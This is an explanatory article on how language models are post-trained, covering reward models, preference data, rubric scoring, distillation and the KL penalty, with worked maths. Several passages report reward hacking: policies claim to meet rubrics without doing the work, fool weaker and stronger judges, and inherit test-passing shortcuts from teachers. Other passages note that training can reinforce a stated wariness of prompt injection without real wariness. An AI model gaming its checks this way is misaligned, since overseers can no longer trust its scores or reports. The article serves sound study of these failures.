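# Proxy objectives and regularisation constraints in the post-training of language models

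## How a language model is post-trained

Post-training is all the training that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant, a reasoning system or an agent. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. The resulting model continues text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions, decline dangerous requests or finish tasks. To make it do so, developers train it on example answers, have people or other models judge which of two answers is better, train further models to predict such judgements, and run automatic checks such as software tests.

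All of these signals are proxies for quality. A preference label records which answer a contractor picked, and a passed test shows only that a program passes that test. Training optimises the proxy directly, and beyond some point the proxy can keep rising without the quality it stands for. Most pipelines therefore include regularisation, a term or limit that restricts how training can change the model. It may penalise drift from an earlier copy of the model, keep good answers probable, or stop answers from growing longer for no benefit. At every stage of the pipeline, developers must decide how strongly to optimise the proxy and what to keep from changing.

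### The model as a probability distribution

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a word for a rule that chooses actions: a *policy*. For a language model the action is a response. Given a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, and running the model means drawing one response from that distribution. The model never lists the responses. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm, the *log-likelihood*, is a sum:

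$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-likelihood −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, an extra token can never raise the sum. An excellent answer of 500 tokens will usually have a far lower log-likelihood than a poor answer of five, so raw log-likelihood is a bad way to compare answers of different lengths.

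Training changes this distribution, and developers need a number for how much. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over responses drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

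Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. A target distribution gives each a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Weighting by the target yields 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. Weighting by the policy yields 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. The order of the two distributions therefore matters, and the difference grows as the policy gives B less probability. With policy probabilities of 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, the figures are 1.61 and 0.64. If the policy gives B zero probability, the first figure is infinite, while the second is log 2, about 0.69.

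The *forward* KL divergence averages over the target, and the *reverse* averages over the policy's own responses. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert calls the forward direction mass-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking. The forward divergence heavily penalises a policy for making any of the target's responses nearly impossible, so a policy that minimises it spreads its probability to cover them all. The reverse divergence penalises the policy only for responses it produces, so the policy can concentrate on A and give B almost no probability with only a modest penalty.

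Developers cannot sum over every possible response to a real prompt. Instead, as Lambert explains, they sample responses from the policy, compute the log-likelihood of each under both models, and average the differences. Because the samples come from the policy, the drift they measure during reinforcement learning is a reverse divergence.

### The stages, as InstructGPT set them

OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models from the pretrained GPT-3, and later pipelines are variations on the process it used. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors, took most of its prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions, and then carried out supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, in that order.

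Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes in the pretrained model and a set of prompts with model answers, about 13,000 prompts in this case, for which the contractors wrote the answers. Out comes a model that responds to instructions instead of merely continuing them. The training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the written answers, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

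Each SFT update makes the next token of a demonstration more probable, given the prompt and the demonstration so far. The forward KL divergence from the distribution of demonstrations to the policy equals the SFT loss minus the entropy of the demonstrations. This entropy measures how varied the demonstrations are, and training the policy does not change it, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount.

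Even at this stage, the loss is only a proxy for the goal. It measures how well the model reproduces the wording of particular people, who had to infer from the prompt alone what a customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass through the data, but they still trained for 16 passes because longer training improved both the reward model's scores and the contractors' ratings.

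The next step is to collect preferences between several responses to the same prompt. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts, with responses mostly from the supervised models. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, which leaves a good deal of individual taste, or noise, in the labels. OpenAI deliberately set different priorities for training and evaluation. When aims conflicted, it put helpfulness to the user first in the training data, but for the final evaluation it told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

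The reward model is trained on these pairs to score responses automatically. Ouyang and colleagues started from a supervised model, removed its last layer so that it would output a single number instead of token probabilities, and trained it to give the chosen response in each pair a higher number than the rejected one. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, both to save computation and because training a larger reward model could be unstable. The reward model has no separate way to learn what the contractors overlooked when they ranked the responses.

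Policy optimisation uses the supervised model, the reward model and a further set of prompts without human labels (about 31,000 for InstructGPT). The algorithm samples responses from the current policy, obtains a score for each, and adjusts the weights to make responses that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable. It then samples again from the updated policy. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, estimates the expected score with a second network and clips its updates to discourage large changes in a token's probability in one step. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), common in newer pipelines, replaces the second network's estimate with the average reward of a group of responses sampled for the same prompt. In its simplest form, it subtracts this average from each reward, so rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the first response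 an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25.

During PPO, OpenAI subtracted from the reward model's score a penalty for drifting from the supervised model. This was meant to limit overoptimisation, where further gains in the proxy reward lower true quality. With such a penalty, maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence to a target distribution, which is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward responses. Lambert stresses that this equivalence holds only with the penalty, which many recent recipes for reasoning models omit. OpenAI also found that PPO made the model worse on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in updates that raise the log-likelihood of pretraining text recovered much of the lost performance without reducing the contractors' preference for the model.

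Developers base their claims and choices on evaluations of the trained models. For InstructGPT, the main measure was contractors' preference on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had labelled none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of its own labellers. Harm was harder to measure. OpenAI first asked contractors whether a response was potentially harmful, but this required too much guessing about how people would use the text. It switched to narrower questions, which Ouyang and colleagues call proxy criteria, such as whether the response denigrated a protected class.

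Training produces many saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and choosing one is itself a step of optimisation. OpenAI chose its final supervised model by its reward-model score on a validation set, rather than by the loss that supervised training minimised. The reward model had been trained to predict contractors' preferences. The 175-billion-parameter supervised model then served as the baseline for the human comparisons. OpenAI also used reward-model scores to choose the introductory prompt for a stronger GPT-3 baseline, and the checkpoints for models trained on two alternative datasets. Any bias in the reward model could therefore affect the baselines as well as the model trained on its scores.

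### Three pipelines of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, human contractors were no longer involved in much of this process. The Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every stage of Olmo 3, so we can see what replaced them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also reports the scores for each stage. The institute's reasoning models, called Think, write out a long chain of reasoning before the answer. They are trained with SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

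In SFT, the model learns to imitate about 2.25 million examples, and stronger language models wrote most of the reasoning in them. QwQ-32B wrote many of the mathematics and code solutions, and DeepSeek R1 wrote the chat and safety responses. Automatic filters removed incomplete reasoning, code that failed its tests and responses that did not follow checkable instructions. GPT-4.1 wrote the tests for one large group of programming problems.

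DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. For each of 200,000 prompts, the team training the Think models took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. They used the difference between the two models as a proxy for preference, without judging each pair. Some of these labels must be wrong, but on average they were useful for training. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, further SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The model could still learn from the contrast between better and worse responses, even though it had little left to gain from imitating the better ones.

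Ettinger and colleagues used about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, with a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. A program compares mathematical answers with a reference, test cases check code, and small functions check whether a response followed instructions such as a word limit. Open-ended chat has no such check, so a language model (Qwen3 32B again) grades the response between 0 and 1. The term "verifiable rewards" is therefore not quite accurate for the whole mixture.

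The stages do not all move the 32-billion-parameter model's scores in the same direction. Olmo 3.1 was made by continuing the same reinforcement-learning run from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL (Olmo 3) | After longer RL (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (checkable instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
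| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, graded by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

DPO raised the chat score by more than nine points and slightly lowered the instruction score. Reinforcement learning then almost doubled the instruction score but erased the entire chat gain. Repeated runs of AlpacaEval differ by only a point or so, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Whether the longer run made a better model depends on which score a developer cares about, and the benchmark suite is itself another proxy for the preferences of future users. The suite also influenced training, because the team used benchmark scores to shortlist SFT and DPO checkpoints before testing the candidates with informal "vibe-test" questions.

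Running DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning seems to help. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 74.1 with DPO in between, against 71.9 when reinforcement learning directly followed SFT. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap is somewhat uncertain, though it is consistent with the team's other comparisons.

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a different pipeline. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, first trains separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist starts from the same pretrained model and goes through its own SFT and then GRPO, with rewards suited to the domain. The last stage merges more than ten specialists into one model by *on-policy distillation*. This stage replaces the round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks used in the previous generation, DeepSeek-V3.2.

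In distillation a student model learns from a teacher. The older way is to collect the teacher's responses and run SFT on them, which amounts to a forward KL divergence with the teacher as target. Its weakness is that the student practises only on text that the teacher wrote. Once in use, the student has to continue its own text, including its own early mistakes, and may find itself in places that the training data never covered. On-policy distillation lets the student write the response. At every position the teacher then supplies its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Since the samples come from the student, the divergence is the reverse one. For DeepSeek-V4, with student $\pi_\theta$ and specialists $\pi_{E_1}, \dots, \pi_{E_N}$, the loss is

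$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where the weights $w_i$ reflect the importance of each specialist, and in practice the student follows the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code. Earlier implementations compared only the probability of the token that the student had actually drawn, which is cheap but noisy. DeepSeek compares the two distributions over the entire vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens and reports steadier training as a result.

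This loss contains no reward term. InstructGPT used the KL divergence as a penalty while maximising a reward score, whereas the final stage of DeepSeek-V4 minimises the divergence itself. Proxy rewards still affect the student through the teachers, which were trained on them. If a coding teacher has learned to pass tests without solving the problem, a student that matches its probabilities will tend to learn that habit along with the skill.

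When no program can check an answer, DeepSeek now scores it with a *generative* reward model, which reasons in text about the response using a rubric before giving a score. This replaces a separate reward model that only outputs a number. The policy itself acts as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as highly robust and the need for human annotation as minimal. The method does save labels, and a model that can reason about a hard task is plausibly a better judge of it than a small scoring network. But because the same weights produce and judge the answer, the policy is likely to repeat some of its misconceptions when judging, and such errors are hard to catch in either role.

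Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run on a consumer's own computer, combines elements of all these recipes. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as SFT, then on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning on several objectives at once. The teacher throughout is Muse Spark, Meta's much larger model. For the first 95% of pretraining, Muse Glimmer's only loss was a KL divergence from Muse Spark's predictions.

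Meta ran SFT for roughly one pass over each dataset to avoid narrowing the variety of the model's responses too early. It also collected responses from Muse Spark's own reinforcement-learning runs, kept those whose reward exceeded a threshold, and favoured the ones from later checkpoints. This filter passes a proxy from one model to the next, because a response that earned its high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring would clear the threshold as easily as a legitimate one, and would stay in the data unless later cleaning removed it. Meta then used on-policy distillation, which it found consistently led to better reinforcement-learning results than going directly from SFT to reinforcement learning.

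The last stage trains the model with rewards from learned reward models, verifiers and signals of task success, and with length penalties that depend on how much reasoning the user has asked for. For example, the model loses reward if it follows an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or an email. It gains reward for completing the legitimate task and for stating in its written reasoning that the planted content is untrustworthy. Training can reinforce this statement without making the model warier, because the statement is easier to check than actual wariness, though the penalty for following the planted instruction gives some protection against that.

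During safety training for Muse Glimmer, the team also tests successive checkpoints on content safety, makes changes where they fall short and tests again. *Muse Glimmer 30B* uses the word "hillclimbs" for this process. Repeated selection using a safety benchmark pushes the model towards higher scores on it, even though no gradient flows from the benchmark into the weights. The more rounds a team runs, the less a good final score shows about the model's safety on requests outside the benchmark.

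## How a reward model is learned from preference data

Developers fit a reward model's scores to comparisons between responses because people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to score each one consistently.

### Where the comparisons come from

The label on a preference pair can come from a contractor (as for InstructGPT), a language model acting as judge, or an assumption about which model writes better (as for Olmo 3). Some datasets record more than which response is better. In the public dataset HelpSteer3, expert annotators use a seven-level scale, from −3 to +3, to grade how much better one response is, and they write their reasons.

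According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a researcher typically sees only the prompt, the responses, the label and sometimes an identifier for the rater. The data usually do not record the rater's state or what they had read earlier, so researchers cannot tell whether a rater studied both answers or clicked through at the end of a shift.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

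$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also presents an equivalent form, in which each response has a positive strength $e^{r}$ and its probability of being preferred is its share of the pair's total strength. A score difference of 1 then puts the strengths in the ratio 2.72 to 1, so the probability is 2.72/3.72, which is again 73%.

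Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

A pair that the model ranks correctly by 3 points adds 0.05 to the loss, a pair ranked correctly by 1 point adds 0.31, and a pair ranked wrongly by 3 points adds 3.05. The gradient on the score difference is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the rejected response being preferred, so the pairs it ranks wrongly have the largest influence.

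If three out of four raters prefer the same response, the loss for that pair is lowest at a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1. If all four agree, or if there is only one label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Other pairs and the end of training keep the difference finite. A large difference may therefore reflect a long training run as much as a strong preference.

### What the comparisons leave open

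The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 2 from every response to another would leave the loss unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this invariance and concludes that a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. The shift does no harm in policy optimisation, which favours some responses over others to the same prompt. It does matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every response that scores above 2. In practice, a reward model uses the same weights for all prompts, which may make its scores roughly comparable across prompts, but the preference labels do not ensure this.

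The scores of responses to a single prompt can also shift relative to each other without changing how well the model fits the data. Suppose raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 5 to the scores of both C and D then leaves the predicted label for every compared pair unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores can be meaningfully compared only when similar training comparisons connect the responses or their features.

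Even with every response connected, several explanations can fit the same choices. Suppose that the answers raters prefer to medical questions are accurate, cite a guideline and advise the reader to see a doctor. If these features always occur together in the training pairs, a model that scores citations fits the labels as well as one that scores accuracy. The two models' scores differ only on a response that has one feature without the other, such as an inaccurate answer with an impressive citation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) stresses that this ambiguity does not depend on the number of comparisons. It would help to add pairs that separate the features, rather than more pairs of the same kind.

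Multiplying all scores by a positive constant preserves their ranking, and therefore ranking accuracy, but can change the trained policy. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses whose scores differ by 1, the optimal policy with β = 1 splits their combined probability 73% to 27%. Tripling the scores changes the split to 95% to 5%, as would cutting β to a third. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. Versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards cancel a constant multiplier in the reward term.

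The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the scale of reward differences, since tripling a difference of 1 raises the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scored response from 73% to 95%. But the scale that best fits the data reflects how consistently raters prefer a response, not how much better it is. For example, all ten raters may prefer an answer without a typo to an otherwise identical one, but split six to four over which of two treatment plans is better. Minimising the loss would then give the two answers a larger reward difference than the two treatment plans, even if the plans differ more in quality.

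### Preferences that no score can reproduce

Raters may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because the three score differences around it must add up to zero. The paper also notes that if half the raters want brief answers and half want detailed ones, their labels average out to an even split, just as they would if no rater had a preference. Identifying the different types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses rather than pairwise choices alone.

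Developers fit the model anyway. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what they get. Write $\omega$ for the actual probability that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $p_r$ for the probability that the scores imply. Up to constants that do not depend on the scores, the loss equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim \tilde P}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega \,\|\, p_r\big)\right]$$

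Here each probability stands for a two-outcome distribution, and $\tilde P$ describes how often each pair appears in the data. Training thus finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences, weighting each pair by its frequency. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the model, and 6.6 when the team had perturbed the data so that no scores could fit. More data brought the fitted scores closer to the best available ones in both cases, but could not remove the misfit in the perturbed case.

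Pukdee and colleagues also find that the model fits exactly when chosen responses come independently from one source and rejected responses from another. The correct score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two sources give to a response. A reward model that perfectly fitted pairs like those of Olmo 3 would therefore measure how much more likely the 32-billion-parameter model was to write a response than the 0.6-billion-parameter one. This difference in likelihood overlaps with quality, but it also includes any habit of style that distinguishes the two models.

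### Between the score, the label and the person

A reward model may mispredict the labels that raters would give, and those labels may not reflect what people want. More comparisons and a larger network can reduce the prediction errors, but they do not correct errors in the labels, which a better reward model reproduces more accurately.

Errors in predicting labels can be large as well as frequent. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry model from Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on a benchmark of labelled pairs. The model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, some by as much as 20 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 20-point difference means odds of almost 500 million to one in favour of the wrong response.

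Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters labelling preference data often answer without holding a real opinion, or construct one on the spot from contextual cues. In two preference datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so adding similar raters would not average it away. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those verdicts therefore depended on whose labels the dataset kept, though this does not establish which verdicts were right.

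Inattention can produce a bias that looks exactly like a preference. Suppose careful thought favours response A by 2 points, but a hurried rater registers only half of this, and a habitual liking for familiar formats favours B by 1.5. B then leads by 0.5 and wins about 62% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can represent such default tastes perfectly, and that the choices alone, without further assumptions, are not enough to separate reward from attention and defaults. A good fit to the labels is therefore not evidence that raters paid attention. Length bias, a taste for longer answers, can enter the labels in the same way.

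### Why a low training error does not guarantee a good policy

Even with flawless labels, a reward model that is accurate on average can train a bad policy. Lukas Fluri and co-authors proved a result of this kind in 2025. Lamparth and colleagues summarise it as showing that bounding the reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret, which is the difference in true reward between the best available policy and the trained one.

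The loss is an average over the comparisons, so a response that rarely appears in them contributes almost nothing to it. The reward model can therefore score that response very inaccurately and still have a low loss. Policy optimisation then raises the probability of the highest-scoring responses, including any that were rare in the comparisons.

Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the reference model's responses to a prompt are ordinary, with a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining one recommends a drug that does not exist. Its true reward is −1, but the reward model gives it 10. The average error over the reference model's responses is only 0.011, and about one in 500 sampled pairs would contain such a response. Yet the optimal policy with β = 1 multiplies the response's probability of 0.001 by $e^{10}$, which is about 22,000. After the probabilities are rescaled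 to sum to 1, the policy recommends the non-existent drug 96% of the time. The average proxy reward rises from 0.01 to about 9.6, while the average true reward falls from −0.001 to −0.96. Doubling β would reduce the drug response's probability to 13%, but would also weaken the effect of every correct score.

A reward model's accuracy depends on how well its training pairs cover the responses it will score, as well as on how well it fits those pairs. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following responses from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly, and the model trained on SHP ranked 78% correctly. The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, reached only 74% and 75%, although they separated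 responses by larger margins than the SHP model did. The comparisons in these two safety datasets were less informative about the differences that mattered in the test. The same problem arises when a policy is optimised against a reward model, because the policy's responses move away from those in the training pairs.

### Using graded labels

When annotators record how much better a response is, the plain Bradley–Terry loss discards the grade. Afsharrad and colleagues compare three common ways of using it. Meta's Llama 2 subtracted a margin $m$ from the score difference:

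$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m\big)$$

Meta experimented with margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the preferred response scores 1 point higher, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. HelpSteer2 instead multiplied the loss by up to 3 for stronger preferences. A third method replaces the certain label with a probability, for example 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.65 for the weakest. The loss is then lowest at a finite score difference, about 2.9 and 0.6 in these two cases.

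Developers choose all these numbers by hand, without a model of how raters assign grades. Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the boundaries between grades together with the scores. On the benchmark RewardBench, their main version beat all three hand-set methods in three of six combinations of base model and dataset, a more mixed result than the paper's summary suggests. In a more detailed comparison with the plain Bradley–Terry model, it made 35% fewer ranking errors, and its average error was 0.5 points rather than 3.8. The number of errors is more reliable evidence than their size, because the method penalises large boundaries and so tends to compress the scale of the scores, which would make the errors smaller even if the rankings had not improved.

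### Reward models that write a judgement first

Generative reward models write a critique before giving a verdict or score. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the human label. The critique lets the model check facts and constraints, and lets people inspect its stated reasons. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is good evidence of sound reasoning, because a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number. A correct verdict between two responses is much weaker evidence that the critique is sound, because random guessing is right half the time.

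*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with those that human experts had written for the same pairs. The critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging. In one example, the model declared two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct and chose the better-structured one. The human annotator had chosen the same account because the other contained errors. Training on verdicts alone rewards a correct verdict equally whether the critique behind it is sound or flawed. Adding a reward for similarity to the human critique improved both the critiques and the accuracy of the verdicts.

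Judges with similar accuracy can differ greatly in the reasons behind their choices. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) from the Qwen team at Alibaba split annotators' reasons into separate points and counted how many a model recovered when it could list only five reasons of its own. They report that OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini reached similar accuracy, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. When asked to compare advertisements with a limit of 100 characters, o3 checked their lengths, while o3-mini favoured the response labelled as under 100 characters in its heading. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to write the heading and ignore the limit.

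The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. This somewhat understates the models' ability, because annotators listed up to seven points and a model may have found valid ones they missed. More worryingly, rewarding correct verdicts alone lowered agreement with the human reasons, while rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised it from 25% to 37%. Training a policy with the resulting judge also improved the policy's score on a creative writing benchmark by 7%.

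### Scoring with rubrics

A rubric lists weighted criteria for judging responses to a particular prompt. A language model, called the verifier, decides whether a response meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as the weighted share of desirable criteria met and undesirable ones avoided. Suppose a medical rubric assigns weights of 5 to advising emergency care, 3 to asking about allergies and −2 to recommending a specific dose. A response that advises emergency care but does neither of the other two scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

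Rubrics have versions of both gaps, since a verifier can misapply a criterion and the criteria can omit something people care about. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had a panel of three frontier models apply the same rubrics to its responses. On the model's medical answers from before training, the weak verifier wrongly marked a criterion as met in 10.3% of cases and wrongly marked one as unmet in 6.8%.

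Training made the wrong acceptances matter far more than these rates suggest. Early in the medical run, the whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit from the weak verifier. By the end, it rejected 65%. With the strong verifier, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied the required content, or mentioned a related topic instead of the specific claim.

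The strong verifier did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. This imbalance is a plausible cause of the losses in correctness and conciseness, though the team did not test it by changing the weights. The judgements without a rubric also came from models.

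A policy can also exploit a verifier by claiming to have met the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on answers that a teacher had written with the rubric in view, then ran reinforcement learning on the rubric score. By step 600, a search for phrases about the answer's own correctness, structure or compliance flagged 75% of the model's responses. The verifier gave full marks to one response to a physics problem that described a derivation without carrying it out and declared that it met the rubric criteria. When Wang, Shi and colleagues regraded the flagged responses and told the verifier to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40.

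Policies can also learn to fool better judging models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes an experiment in which policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size tested. Judges that reasoned before scoring held up better during training, but the policies trained against them learned to fool the stronger "gold" judge that the researchers used to measure true quality. The review also reports that policies trained on rubrics written from a reference answer scored 35.9 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, while those trained on rubrics written without one scored 32.0.

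## How the KL penalty works in policy optimisation

Maximising a reward model's scores moves a policy away from the responses that the reward model scores most accurately, and the KL penalty discourages that movement. For each sampled response, training subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward based on how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference model.

### The objective and its optimum

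For a prompt $x$, policy optimisation with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and β the price of drift. With β = 2, an extra nat of divergence pays only if it raises the average reward by more than 2 points.

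The formula for the optimal policy follows directly from this objective. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one, and writing $r$ as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ brings the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators summed to one over all responses. Dividing them by their sum $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution,

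$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy appears only in the second term, so the objective is highest when that divergence is zero, at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is adequate, B is somewhat better, and C is a bad answer that the reward model overrates. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the reward model gives them scores of 0, 1 and 5. The formula then yields these optimal policies:

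| Policy | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.538 | 0.368 | 0.094 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.499 | 2.76 | 1.67 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.987 | 4.95 | 4.48 |

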